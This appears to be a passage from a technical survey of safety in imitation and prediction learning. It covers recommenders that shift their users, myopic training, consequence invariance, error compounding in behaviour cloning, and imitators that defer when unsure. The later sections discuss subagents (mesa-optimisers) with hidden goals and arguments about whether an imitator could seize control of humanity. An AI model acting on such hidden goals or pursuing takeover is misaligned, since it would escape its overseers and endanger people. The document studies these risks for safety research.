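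It did not work in a third experiment, which used a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small network that learned to predict clicks. Showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic. Users who liked what they saw were also more likely to come back, so the mix of users changed over time.

With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster, and interests changed more overall. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than plain training when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Context swapping had no clear effect on these shifts, and it made learning worse without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it didn't suit this environment because the copies became different from one another, so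 a good recommendation in one was not necessarily good in another.

The recommender would have shifted its users under any training method, because Krueger and colleagues built those effects into the site. Their networks were tiny by current standards, so the failure rates can't be applied to today's systems. But the two simple tests show that developers can reveal a hidden incentive by altering how they choose between models, without changing the loss.

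### Myopic training and its limits

Myopic training scores each output only on its immediate loss, not on its later effects. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski uses the term "partial agency" for systems that optimise some effects of their outputs and ignore others. A myopic predictor is one example, because it fits its predictions to the world but does not steer the world to make them come true.

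In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) define a myopic predictor as one that makes each output the best prediction it can, without making early outputs worse to make later ones easier. They contrast it with an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, which might choose an inaccurate continuation now because it leads to a more predictable conversation. On a fixed file the two could get the same loss, because neither can change what comes next.

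Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict recorded text, to produce a myopic model. The training objective doesn't directly reward anything long-term, so gradient descent would have to take an extra step to make the model optimize for later results. The goal of prediction is also simple to specify once a model represents the world well. And information about its own situation as an AI in training helps a model only slightly in predicting most text.

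Hubinger and colleagues don't think these reasons settle the matter. People plan ahead, so a model that predicts people well needs some machinery for planning. Gradient descent might later reuse that machinery for the model's own outputs, which they think is especially likely if reinforcement learning follows. They also expect that a model will eventually predict better if it understands its own situation, for instance when predicting text by other AI systems.

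Another worry is that a capable predictor has to manage its own resources, such as deciding which details deserve the most computation. It might come to treat the outside world as one more resource for making predictions. Hubinger and colleagues say it would be very hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model draws the boundary between itself and the world in the right place. A myopic score is therefore weaker evidence than a myopic model. (A network could also come to have goals unrelated to prediction, which is a separate problem.)

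Training on the model's own outputs weakens the case further. Hubinger and colleagues consider ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples much like more pretraining, but they see a higher risk that the model will imitate AI systems or produce self-fulfilling prophecies if it generated the examples itself.

### Planning ahead inside a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not myopic in every sense. A transformer builds up an internal state at each word of a text, and the states at later words can draw on the earlier ones. Training adds up the log losses for all the words. For a text of two words, with internal states $h_1$ and $h_2$, the total is

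$$L=\ell_1(h_1)+\ell_2(h_1,h_2)$$

The gradient of this total with respect to $h_1$ includes a term from $\ell_2$. Gradient descent can therefore train the network to compute something at the first word that helps only with the second. If the network has little spare capacity, this may make the first prediction slightly worse.

To test whether transformers prepare information for later predictions, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained transformers with the gradients from later losses to earlier states removed. They found clear evidence that ordinary transformers do this on an artificial task. On natural language, most of the information that helped later predictions seemed to be information the current prediction needed anyway, although preparation increased with model size.

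When the text is fixed, training can reward this kind of planning without rewarding steering. The network's first internal state can affect how well it predicts the second word, but it can't change that word, which is already in the file. Likewise, the courier's imitator could use some of Monday's computation to prepare for Tuesday's forecast, which would improve the forecast without changing where the courier goes on Tuesday.

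The difference between predicting and steering is smaller when a model writes its own text, because each word it samples becomes part of the input for the next. A model that predicts poetry well may have to anticipate a rhyme and choose earlier words that lead up to it, since poets do the same. Log loss on the poets' text rewards this copied planning only as far as it matches what they wrote. If engineers then score whole poems with reinforcement learning, they reward early words for the later words they make possible. The model can get that reward by using planning abilities it learned from prediction.

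### Consequence invariance

Bengio and colleagues set an informal rule that the effects of a predictor's answers, whether actual, expected or desired, must not influence the training objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions. This rule would forbid population-based training on live results, even if each learner used ordinary gradient descent between rounds of copying.

They also give a formal version. Take all possible histories of the world and rearrange their futures, keeping the past the same and every prior probability unchanged. For a rearrangement $\sigma$, let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ answers the rearranged question. An objective $J$ is *consequence-invariant* if

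$$J(\sigma Q)=J(Q)$$

for every such rearrangement. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to go from $\sigma Q$ to $\sigma Q'$ as from $Q$ to $Q'$.

Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but using one sends tomorrow's parcels east and using the other sends them west, and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If an objective scores the first predictor higher because the parcels go east, then swapping east and west in every future would make it score the second higher, so the objective is not consequence-invariant.

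The formal version has gaps, some of which Bengio and colleagues point out. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random, and the predictor's forecasts influence which way it goes. An invariant predictor can't pull the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must be matched by an equal pull towards −5. But it could pull the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

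The new courier is equally predictable whether the forecast announced is 0.96 or 0.04, so a reward for predictability stays the same when left and right are swapped. That swap alone would not reveal the incentive to steer her. The informal rule does exclude the reward, because the firm would be scoring the forecast on turns that the forecast had influenced. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the informal and formal versions for future work, and they say that the formal version is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

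### From invariance to a safety bound

Training without a reward for steering could still produce a harmful predictor by accident, so Bengio and colleagues put a limit on the probability of this. In their design, a guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates of harm to decide whether to release each answer. They count a predictor as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it raises the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering.

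They group predictors by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors that random initialisation would produce at any level of loss, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C\times R$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because training can raise the dangerous share to at most $C\times R$ at each level of loss, so the average over all levels can't be higher.

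It is hard to show that $R$ and $C$ are small. For $R$, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

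Errors in a neural network may be far from independent. One faulty rule, such as treating friendly messages as harmless, could cause all 10,000 misjudgements. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find them would not prove the claim.

The main reason given for expecting $C$ to be small is consequence invariance, which removes any direct signal that would lead training towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them for some other reason, such as simplicity. The argument also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail, and that nobody chose the data or the prior probabilities to cause harm. It does not cover misuse of honest predictions or harm from honest mistakes.

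### Does such a predictor leave itself out of the world?

The counterfactual oracle is designed to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. A predictor might seem to have the same limitation if its training ignores the effects of its answers. Its forecasts would then be wrong whenever people acted on them.

Bengio and colleagues avoid it by treating the release of an answer as an event whose effects the predictor can forecast. Someone can ask what the new courier will do if the firm posts 0.9, and an accurate predictor answers 0.82. The training signal still doesn't depend on what she does after reading an answer. LawZero describes the effects of a prediction as "simply more causal chains" for the system to model.

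A separate program then looks for an answer that stays accurate after its release. If $\tilde Q$ stands for the released answer, the program needs a probability $q$ that satisfies

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the event, $x$ is the context, and "do" means that somebody releases the answer $q$. For the new courier, the program finds 0.5. For the intensive care unit with the 70% threshold, no forecast satisfies the equation, so the program releases one that comes as close as possible to satisfying it.

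The objection therefore fails in principle, but in practice the predictor has to learn how people respond to its answers from records that may contain few examples of anyone reading them. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. They also assume that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past, which may be least certain for people's reactions to a new kind of machine.

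Their design still needs a way to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. In the newspaper's bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if printed. Bengio and colleagues let the surrounding program choose between such forecasts by rules that people have written and audited, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. Under that rule the newspaper would print 10%, and the bank would probably survive because the program's developers had decided in advance which forecast to prefer.

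## How far can an imperfect imitator stray once it acts?

Real networks never meet the last of the five conditions, which is to reach the exact optimum. The remaining error can matter even if it is tiny on average, because a deployed robot makes thousands of choices and a single bad one may cause harm.

### A rare action barely changes the loss

Suppose the courier never runs a red light, but the imitator gives running one a probability of 0.0001 at every junction and keeps her actual choices in the right proportions to each other. It then gives everything she does a probability 0.01% too low, which adds $-\ln 0.9999$, or about 0.0001 nats, to the log loss at each junction. The firm would struggle to notice this, because if every junction were as hard to predict as the original fork, the average loss over a million recorded turns would have a random error of about 0.0006 nats. But a robot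 steered by the imitator through 10,000 junctions has a 63% chance ($1-0.9999^{10{,}000}$) of running at least one red light.

The limit on this risk depends on the total extra loss over a run, not the loss per step. This total, $D$, measured in nats, is the KL divergence from the demonstrator's runs to the imitator's. Grouping outcomes together never increases a KL divergence, so the chance that the imitator ever does something the demonstrator never does is at most $1-e^{-D}$. Here $D$ is 1 nat, and the robot's 63% risk equals this maximum. To guarantee a risk below one in a million over 10,000 junctions, the firm would need an extra loss of no more than about $10^{-10}$ nats per junction. The loss also gives no extra weight to dangerous actions, so running a red light adds the same loss as a harmless detour of equal probability.

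Any finite reverse KL would rule out running the red light, just as it ruled out parking across the road. Log loss measures the forward KL, which averages over the demonstrator's actions, so an action she never takes adds nothing to it.

Reverse KL gives much weaker protection against things the demonstrator does very rarely. With a reverse KL of 1 nat over a whole run, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator can still have a chance of nearly 6% under the imitator. Omissions also add little to reverse KL. An imitator that always skipped a safety check the courier makes one time in ten would add only 0.11 nats each time the check could be made.

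### How errors compound

One wrong turn can also lead to others, because an imitator that leaves the courier's usual streets meets situations missing from the file, where it is more likely to go wrong again. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss of performance can grow with the square of the length of the task.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the reasoning. Suppose an imitator errs with probability $e$ at each step in familiar situations and never recovers from its first error. That error comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps of a run of length $T$. Summing over $t$ gives about $T^2e/2$ expected spoiled steps when $Te$ is small. For 100 junctions and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number is 4.9, compared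 with 0.1 for an imitator that recovers at once from each error.

Ross and colleagues state the general bound. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(\text{imitator})\le J(\text{demonstrator})+T^2e$$

Some tasks really do show this quadratic growth, so no better bound holds for every task.

The bound improves if mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the demonstrator could take over after any single mistake and finish the run at an extra cost of at most $u$, which is small for a missed turn but may not be for a collision. An imitator with error rate $e$ in the situations it reaches itself then adds at most $uTe$ to the cost. DAgger collects the demonstrator's labels in those situations because the bound depends on the error rate there.

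*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, advises robotics developers to test complete runs as well as measure loss on held-out demonstrations, because a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to observations the robot has never encountered.

### Log loss and whole runs

The quadratic bound starts from an error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training on log loss can do much better than that bound suggests, because minimising the total log loss of the recorded runs amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole runs.

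Their argument is simplest for a deterministic demonstrator, who always acts the same way in the same situation. Suppose the imitator and the demonstrator each choose an action at every step, but only one of them has its choices carried out. Until they first disagree, the run is the same whichever one that is. The chance of at least one disagreement in a run is therefore the same in both cases, so an imitator that gets through most of the demonstrator's runs without disagreeing also gets through most of its own.

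Suppose there are $n$ recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. If a run can earn a total reward between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator falls short of the demonstrator by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With 10,000 runs, a million candidates and $\delta=0.01$, the shortfall is at most 1.5% of $R$, however many steps a run has. When each step earns its own reward, $R$ grows with $T$, so this bound grows linearly instead of quadratically. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the normalised shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

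This is consistent with the older results because the improvement depends on using the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. Demonstrators who vary their choices, like the courier, are also harder to imitate. The shortfall then generally shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and when every step earns a reward, the number of runs needed can again grow with $T^2$.

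*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites earlier work showing that log loss cannot be used to imitate a deterministic expert with continuous actions, such as exact steering angles, in a deterministic environment.

Even where the bound holds, it covers only average reward. A shortfall of 1.5% could be a slight delay on every run or complete failure on 1.5% of them. The bound also requires a limit $R$ on how much reward a single run can lose, and for some accidents nobody can name a sensible limit.

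### Demonstrators the model can't match

The bound also assumes that one candidate is exactly right. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the case where none is, such as when a small network learns from all the text on the internet. They measured the gap between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their probability distributions over whole runs, which is zero only when the distributions are the same. Minimizing log loss can select a policy whose distance from the demonstrator is about $T$ times the best candidate's.

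More data does not prevent this growth, and neither does replacing log loss with another loss that scores one step at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the growth can occur with every such method. A method that compares candidates over whole runs avoids it, but takes too much computation to be practical. For one simple family of sequence models, they also show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth altogether.

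A demonstrator's slips cause a different problem if the aim is to match her at her best. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models her as following a good policy but taking a random wrong action with some probability at each step. If she slips at one step in five, only about one 31-step run in a thousand has no slips. The paper proves that an offline learner may need a number of recorded runs that grows exponentially with the run length $T$, even if it knows how often she slips and what her slips look like. If the learner instead asks her what she would do in the situations it reaches, the number of runs it needs grows only polynomially.

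They tested this by training networks to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and to solve school mathematics problems. Their on-policy method did far better than offline cloning when the expert was noisy, and about as well when the expert was clean. So although offline training removes the incentive to steer, it can leave the imitator unprepared for its own mistakes. DAgger's separate rounds reduce this trade-off.

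### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Most of these results assume that the world resets after each run, so a robot that crashes can start over. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for a world that never resets. It starts out ignorant and learns while it acts. At every step it can act or let the demonstrator choose the action.

1. The imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies, called models, and a prior weight for each. After every action the demonstrator takes, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged:

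$$w(\pi\mid h)\;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k\,:\,\text{demonstrator acted}}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})$$

2. It ranks the models by weight. A model counts as a top model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The developers choose $\alpha$ in advance, and a smaller value lets in more models.

3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any top model gives, and acts with that probability.

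4. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, written $\theta$, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two top models remain for the courier's fork. The true one gives left probability 0.8 and right 0.2, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.3. The robot goes left with probability 0.7, goes right with probability 0.2, and asks the courier with probability 0.1. Including her answers, it goes left 78% of the time and right 22%.

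Because the imitator takes the minimum across its top models, the robot cannot choose the red light if any one of them rules it out. If the imitator averaged its models instead, a single mistaken model could leave the red light with some probability.

### Five theorems

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true demonstrator, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions, and $s=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}(24/w+12)$. Cohen and colleagues prove the following.

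1. Requests for help become rare. The expected sum of $\theta^3$ over the imitator's whole life is at most $s$. The total number of requests may still be infinite, but the chance of one must shrink towards zero.

2. The true demonstrator stays among the top models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The other three theorems concern runs on which this happens.

3. The imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. At each step, add up the differences between the two over all actions. The expected sum of the cubes of these totals is at most $s/(1-\alpha/w)$.

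4. The reverse KL over the first $t$ steps is at most
$$\frac{s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}-\ln(1-\alpha/w)$$
so the average per step tends to zero.

5. Events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely. If an event within the first $t$ steps has probability $p$ when the demonstrator always acts, then the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays on top is at most
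$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

The last two results follow from one inequality. While the true model is among the top models, the lowest probability they assign to any action is no higher than the demonstrator's. When the imitator asks, the demonstrator chooses the action. So the overall probability of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times hers. In the example above, "right" reaches this limit, at 1.1 × 0.2. The factors from each step multiply over a run.

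An action that the demonstrator never takes has probability zero, and multiplying zero by any number of factors still gives zero. The chance that this imitator ever takes such an action is therefore at most $\alpha/w$. The ordinary imitator, by contrast, had a 63% chance of running a red light within 10,000 junctions.

### How useful is the guarantee?

For events that are merely rare, the fifth theorem is far too weak to use as a safety estimate. Its proof implies that the bound is uninformative unless $p$ is below $e^{-(t^2s)^{1/3}}$. With two actions, a true model that starts with half the weight, $\alpha=0.05$ and 1,000 steps, that threshold is about $10^{-4284}$. The bound is loose partly because of the factor $1+\theta$, which is largest when the imitator always asks, even though such an imitator behaves exactly like the demonstrator.

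The method did much better in a small simulation that Cohen and colleagues ran with their travel agent, who chooses four restaurant features for each of three clients. Each feature has one of three probabilities, which gives 531,441 possible demonstrators. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation at only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help at about 4% of those. If all the models start with equal weight, the first theorem only bounds the sum at about $2\times10^{50}$, although the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The second theorem is much more informative here, because it bounds the chance of ever losing the true model at about five in a billion.

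The simulation satisfied all the assumptions by construction, but they are harder to meet elsewhere. The true demonstrator must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. They hope a close approximation would be enough but haven't proved it. Developers also have to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$, and the bounds then grow roughly with the fourth power of $1/w$.

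The fourth and fifth theorems add a condition called fairness, which requires the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Drivers who cut in front of robots but not in front of cyclists would break this condition, as would a courier who changed her riding because the robot had been driving.

Computation is the other obstacle. Half a million models were manageable because each client's preferences split into separate features. The theory also covers a list of every program that runs in linear time, but no computer could work through that list in practice, and nobody can list every setting of a large neural network. Some earlier driving and robotics experiments used a version of the idea that needed less computation. The imitator deferred to the demonstrator when several networks disagreed, which made it more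 robust. However, networks trained on the same file can share a mistake, and then they agree and the imitator doesn't defer. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the theorems, therefore presents them as a starting point for practical work.

### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

When the demonstrator knew something the imitator can't see, the imitator can also go wrong in a way that looks like steering, even if it predicts the file perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls this error self-delusion.

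Suppose that each day one of two roads is fast and the other slow, and each is equally likely to be the fast one. The courier hears on the radio which road is fast and takes it on 90% of her trips. She arrives on time on 80% of trips by the fast road and 40% of trips by the slow one. The file records her turns and arrival times but not the radio report.

The robot has no radio, so on its first trip it takes each road with probability 0.5. It happens to go left and arrives late. A late arrival is three times as likely on the slow road (60% against 20%), so the chance that the left road is fast drops from 50% to 25%. But the imitator learned from days when the courier chose the turns. When she went left and arrived late, left was still the fast road 75% of the time, because she was nine times as likely to go left if it was fast. The imitator treats the robot's random turn as if it carried the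 same information as the courier's choice.

| Late trips on the left so far | True chance that left is fast | Chance implied by the file | Best probability of "left" next, given what the robot knows | The imitator's probability of "left" next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

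Each late arrival makes the robot more likely to go left again. Training never rewarded it for using that road, even though the repeated choice looks deliberate. On days when it happens to turn right first, it tends to get stuck on the right-hand road in the same way. An imitator that steered to lower its loss would instead favour whichever road made the courier easier to predict, regardless of its first turn.

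Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this with a choice between several slot machines. They modelled an expert who knows which machine pays best, then used the model to choose without that knowledge. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, two of three runs settled on a worse machine. When it learned only from the payouts, all three runs ended up mostly playing the best one. They also imagined a restaurant chatbot that wrongly says cheeseburgers are on the menu, then repeats the claim after being corrected because it treats its own earlier statement as evidence.

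More demonstrations don't solve the problem, because the robot's predictions are already right for days when the courier drives. One remedy is to let the robot drive and score its predictions against what the courier says she would do, as in DAgger. This is needed here even if the network can copy her perfectly on the recorded drives. In the version that Ortega and colleagues analyse, no gradient flows back through the sampled turns, so training does not reward the robot for choosing turns that make her answers easier to predict. The problem also becomes negligible if the robot can observe what the courier knew, for example from a traffic sign at the fork.

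The conservative imitator avoids part of the error because it updates its models only on the demonstrator's actions. But its fairness condition fails here because, given what the imitator observes, the same action has different results depending on who chose it. When the courier goes left, she has a 76% chance of arriving on time, while the robot's first left turn has only a 60% chance of success.

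### Copying a correlate instead of a cause

The imitator can also respond to the wrong cue even when the right one is visible. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well because drivers usually keep braking for several frames, so the network can get a low loss by braking only when the light is already on. When the network drives the car, nobody presses the brake first, so the light stays off and the car keeps moving towards a pedestrian.

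The car is only continuing what it was already doing, though someone watching might think it was pursuing a goal of its own. A network that saw the road but not the dashboard would have to learn from the pedestrian.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by displaying the player's previous move on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, this extra information lowered the imitator's loss on held-out demonstrations but also lowered its score when it played. They also cite driving experiments in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. On the road, it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

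"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes training one network to act on many subsets of its inputs, then finding which subset contains the real causes of the expert's actions. One version asks the expert what to do in the situations where policies using different subsets disagree most, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. The other lets the network act using different subsets and favours those that earn the most reward. It needs no expert, but it selects policies by their consequences, so it could also favour one that earns its reward by controlling its environment.

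## Can a trained imitator have goals of its own?

Some researchers worry that a trained imitator could really have a goal of its own, unlike the car that kept driving towards the pedestrian, which only looked as if it had one. Part of the network would then choose outputs for their consequences, to achieve something other than accurate prediction. Researchers call what this part pursues an inner goal, and the part itself a mesa-optimiser or, more plainly, a subagent.

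### What the diagram leaves out

The causal diagram shows what the best policies can gain under the log score, but not which of many equally accurate networks training will produce. Suppose the courier's file never shows 30 of the junctions in the robot's district, each with two exits. There are over a billion ways ($2^{30}$) to choose exits at those junctions, and an imitator that copies the courier perfectly on the file could follow any of them without changing its loss. Which one it follows depends on inductive bias, the learning algorithm's preference among solutions that fit equally well.

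Two networks can also make the same predictions for different reasons. One might have learned the courier's habits. Another might contain a subagent whose goal is an empty road, and which predicts her accurately only because bad predictions would lead training to change it. To analyse the network with the subagent, we would have to add a node $G$ for the subagent's goal, and the diagram would then contain this path:

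$$Q \to B \to E \to G$$

The theorem in *Agent Incentives* implies that the path permits an instrumental control incentive over later events. The subagent's goal gives it a reason to steer those events, even though the log score does not. Consequence invariance would not rule this out, because training could still favour a network containing such a subagent for its simplicity.

So the dispute is about how likely training is to produce such a network. Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) think imitation training is very unlikely to produce one that wipes out humanity, and they reply to six arguments that it might.

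### Would a good imitation seize control?

Cohen and Hutter observe that no one has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore imitate people very poorly, whereas training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from them. They conclude that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe must carefully justify every step of the argument. They also want regulators to treat imitators differently from systems that plan over the long term.

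When Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, one commenter accepted its conclusion but not this argument. The commenter said that people may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, not because they didn't want to, and that nobody has data on what a person would do with that much power. The commenter would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would, if they could, take $10 trillion without other people's broad consent. Another participant replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before then, that people usually gain power gradually, and that many imitators would hold one another in check. The commenter agreed that extra wealth matters less as people get richer, but still thought imitators were safe mainly because they would not be very powerful.

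This objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, since even tyrants usually want their subjects alive. It also makes the imitator's abilities important. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect pure imitation to make a model more capable than the people it imitates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the opposite view. Developers train models on nearly all written text, so a model can plan with broader knowledge than any individual has. It can also use specialised search programs, write its own tools and run on many machines, and copying itself might be enough to take it past human ability. Even a network that imitated every person faithfully could end up in a position that no person has been in, and its training data would contain no example of what to do there.

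### A subagent that directs attention

The oldest of the six arguments is about systems that answer questions, not imitators. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied to people who thought that such a system would need no goals. He argued that it would need them "in order to decide how to think". It would have to choose what to learn, which strategies to try and how to pick one answer from all the possible ones. He thought a process powerful enough to do this well would be frightening if it didn't share human values. He compared it to natural selection, which favoured humans only for reproducing but gave them drives of their own.

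Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument about imitators:

1. Imitating people means predicting them, and very good prediction sometimes takes choices about where to direct attention.
2. A subagent makes those choices with the goal of an accurate prediction.
3. Most goals are easiest to achieve with control over humanity and its resources.
4. The subagent recognises this and takes control.

Cohen and Hutter point out that step 3 is most plausible for long-term goals, and accurate prediction is a short-term one. Their main reply is about what the subagent would believe about its own actions. It could have a narrow model, in which its choices affect only the rest of the computation and the accuracy of the prediction, or a wide model, in which its choices change the state of a computer on Earth, which then affects other things. If both models fit everything the subagent has observed, it should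 rely on the simpler one. They argue that the narrow model is simpler, so the subagent would never see a way to take control.

The narrow model fits the subagent's experience because engineers design computers so that a computation has no visible effect outside the machine until it produces its output. A strange enough computation might affect the world in another way by making the hardware malfunction. But this is very unlikely to happen by accident, and a subagent with the narrow model has no reason to try it.

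It is less obvious that the narrow model is simpler, because the network already needs a detailed model of Earth, including the computer, to predict people. Cohen and Hutter argue that the narrow model is still simpler, because a model of Earth covers only what the subagent actually does. To choose between actions, the subagent must also work out what would follow from the actions it doesn't take. The wide model therefore needs an extra rule, which is not part of the laws of physics, for finding one particular computer in the model of Earth and changing its state to match the action under consideration.

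By a rough calculation, the length of this rule greatly reduces the wide model's weight. Suppose the subagent halves a model's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. Picking out one machine among ten billion takes about 33 bits, so the wide model would get about a ten-billionth of the narrow model's weight. Training on a fixed file would never change this ratio, because both models predict the same results. A subagent concerned only with the courier's next turn would also gain little from the wide model. Controlling her turn would remove at most the remaining 0.72 bits of loss, and multiplying that by the wide model's weight gives an expected gain of less than a ten-billionth of a bit.

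The extra rule could be much shorter than that. A network trained on text about AI may already represent data centres, training runs and the system it belongs to, because this helps it predict such text. If five more bits could identify its own computer, the wide model would have about 3% of the narrow model's weight. The possible gain would also be larger if the subagent cared about accuracy over many years. Cohen and Hutter answer that training produces a subagent only to the extent that it helps prediction, and that modelling what happens after the prediction would be wasted effort.

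That answer is convincing for an imitator trained only on the courier's file, but less so for a deployed language model that reads its own earlier outputs alongside people's replies to them. Those replies are evidence that its outputs affect the world, which the narrow model cannot explain.

### A plan inside a prediction

Yudkowsky argued in a January 2023 tweet that a network that can simulate a person working out how to achieve something must be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitation requires only the kind of planning that people do, which is fairly good but a bit lazy. They also deny that a network with this ability must use it to pursue a goal in the world.

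A planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what each action does. Given the goal of manufacturing computers and the use of a keyboard, it might return keystrokes that would send the necessary emails and make the necessary payments, but no computers will be made unless something types those keystrokes. The network that imitates the courier might use a routine like this to work out her quickest way to the next customer, and would then use the answer to predict her turn.

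Cohen and Hutter describe a dangerous case in which the routine's list of actions consists of writing values into the memory where it stores its plans. Producing a plan would then also carry it out. But such a list wouldn't help the network predict people, who don't act by writing to its memory.

A deployed imitator acts on its predictions, so it can still carry out a plan that the routine attributes to the courier. The goal behind that plan would be the courier's, as the network represents it, and that representation could be wrong.

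### Learning to plan better than the demonstrator

*Imitation learning considered unsafe* (Krueger, 2019) is about that kind of misunderstanding. A flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should learn something close to the planning process behind a person's decisions, but probably not the exact process. If the person plans only a certain distance ahead, or stops wanting more of something once they have enough, the imitator might learn the planning without the limit. Krueger thinks the same could happen with any demonstrator that plans over a long horizon, though he says he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

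Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would correct the mistake. Suppose an unlimited planner is 10 bits simpler to describe than the courier's own way of planning, so it starts with about 1,000 times the weight. If it gives each of her recorded choices half the probability that the correct model does, the two models have equal weight after 10 choices, and after 40 the unlimited planner has about a billionth of the correct model's weight. If unlimited planning meant taking over the world to make sure of a delivery, the first few mornings of ordinary deliveries would greatly reduce the planner's weight.

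They also consider a mixed model, in which the courier acts like a person in most situations but plans perfectly in a few. This model could fit the file if she happened to do the best possible thing in those few situations. But it would be more complicated than a model in which she always acts like a person, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

In an online discussion, Krueger called the point about data a very good argument but hadn't decided whether it was decisive. He was imagining a deep neural network, which does not keep a list of hypotheses and weigh them. Such a network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits that people place on their plans, and there could be a dangerous period in between when it planned without those limits.

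During offline training, nothing carries out the network's outputs, so its developers could wait for that period to pass. A harder problem is that some limits may take a very long time to learn. If the courier plans a day ahead, a planner that looks a year ahead will agree with her at almost every junction. If they differ on only one choice in 1,000, it takes about 40,000 recorded choices to get the 40 informative ones. A limit that never affected a recorded choice would leave no evidence in the file.

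Another version of the worry is that two very similar explanations might get mixed up in a large, messy network. Cohen and Hutter answer that training scores each explanation by how well it fits the data, so an advanced algorithm will probably find any small change that would improve the fit. This answer applies only to limits that show up in the data.

### Continuing a story about a takeover

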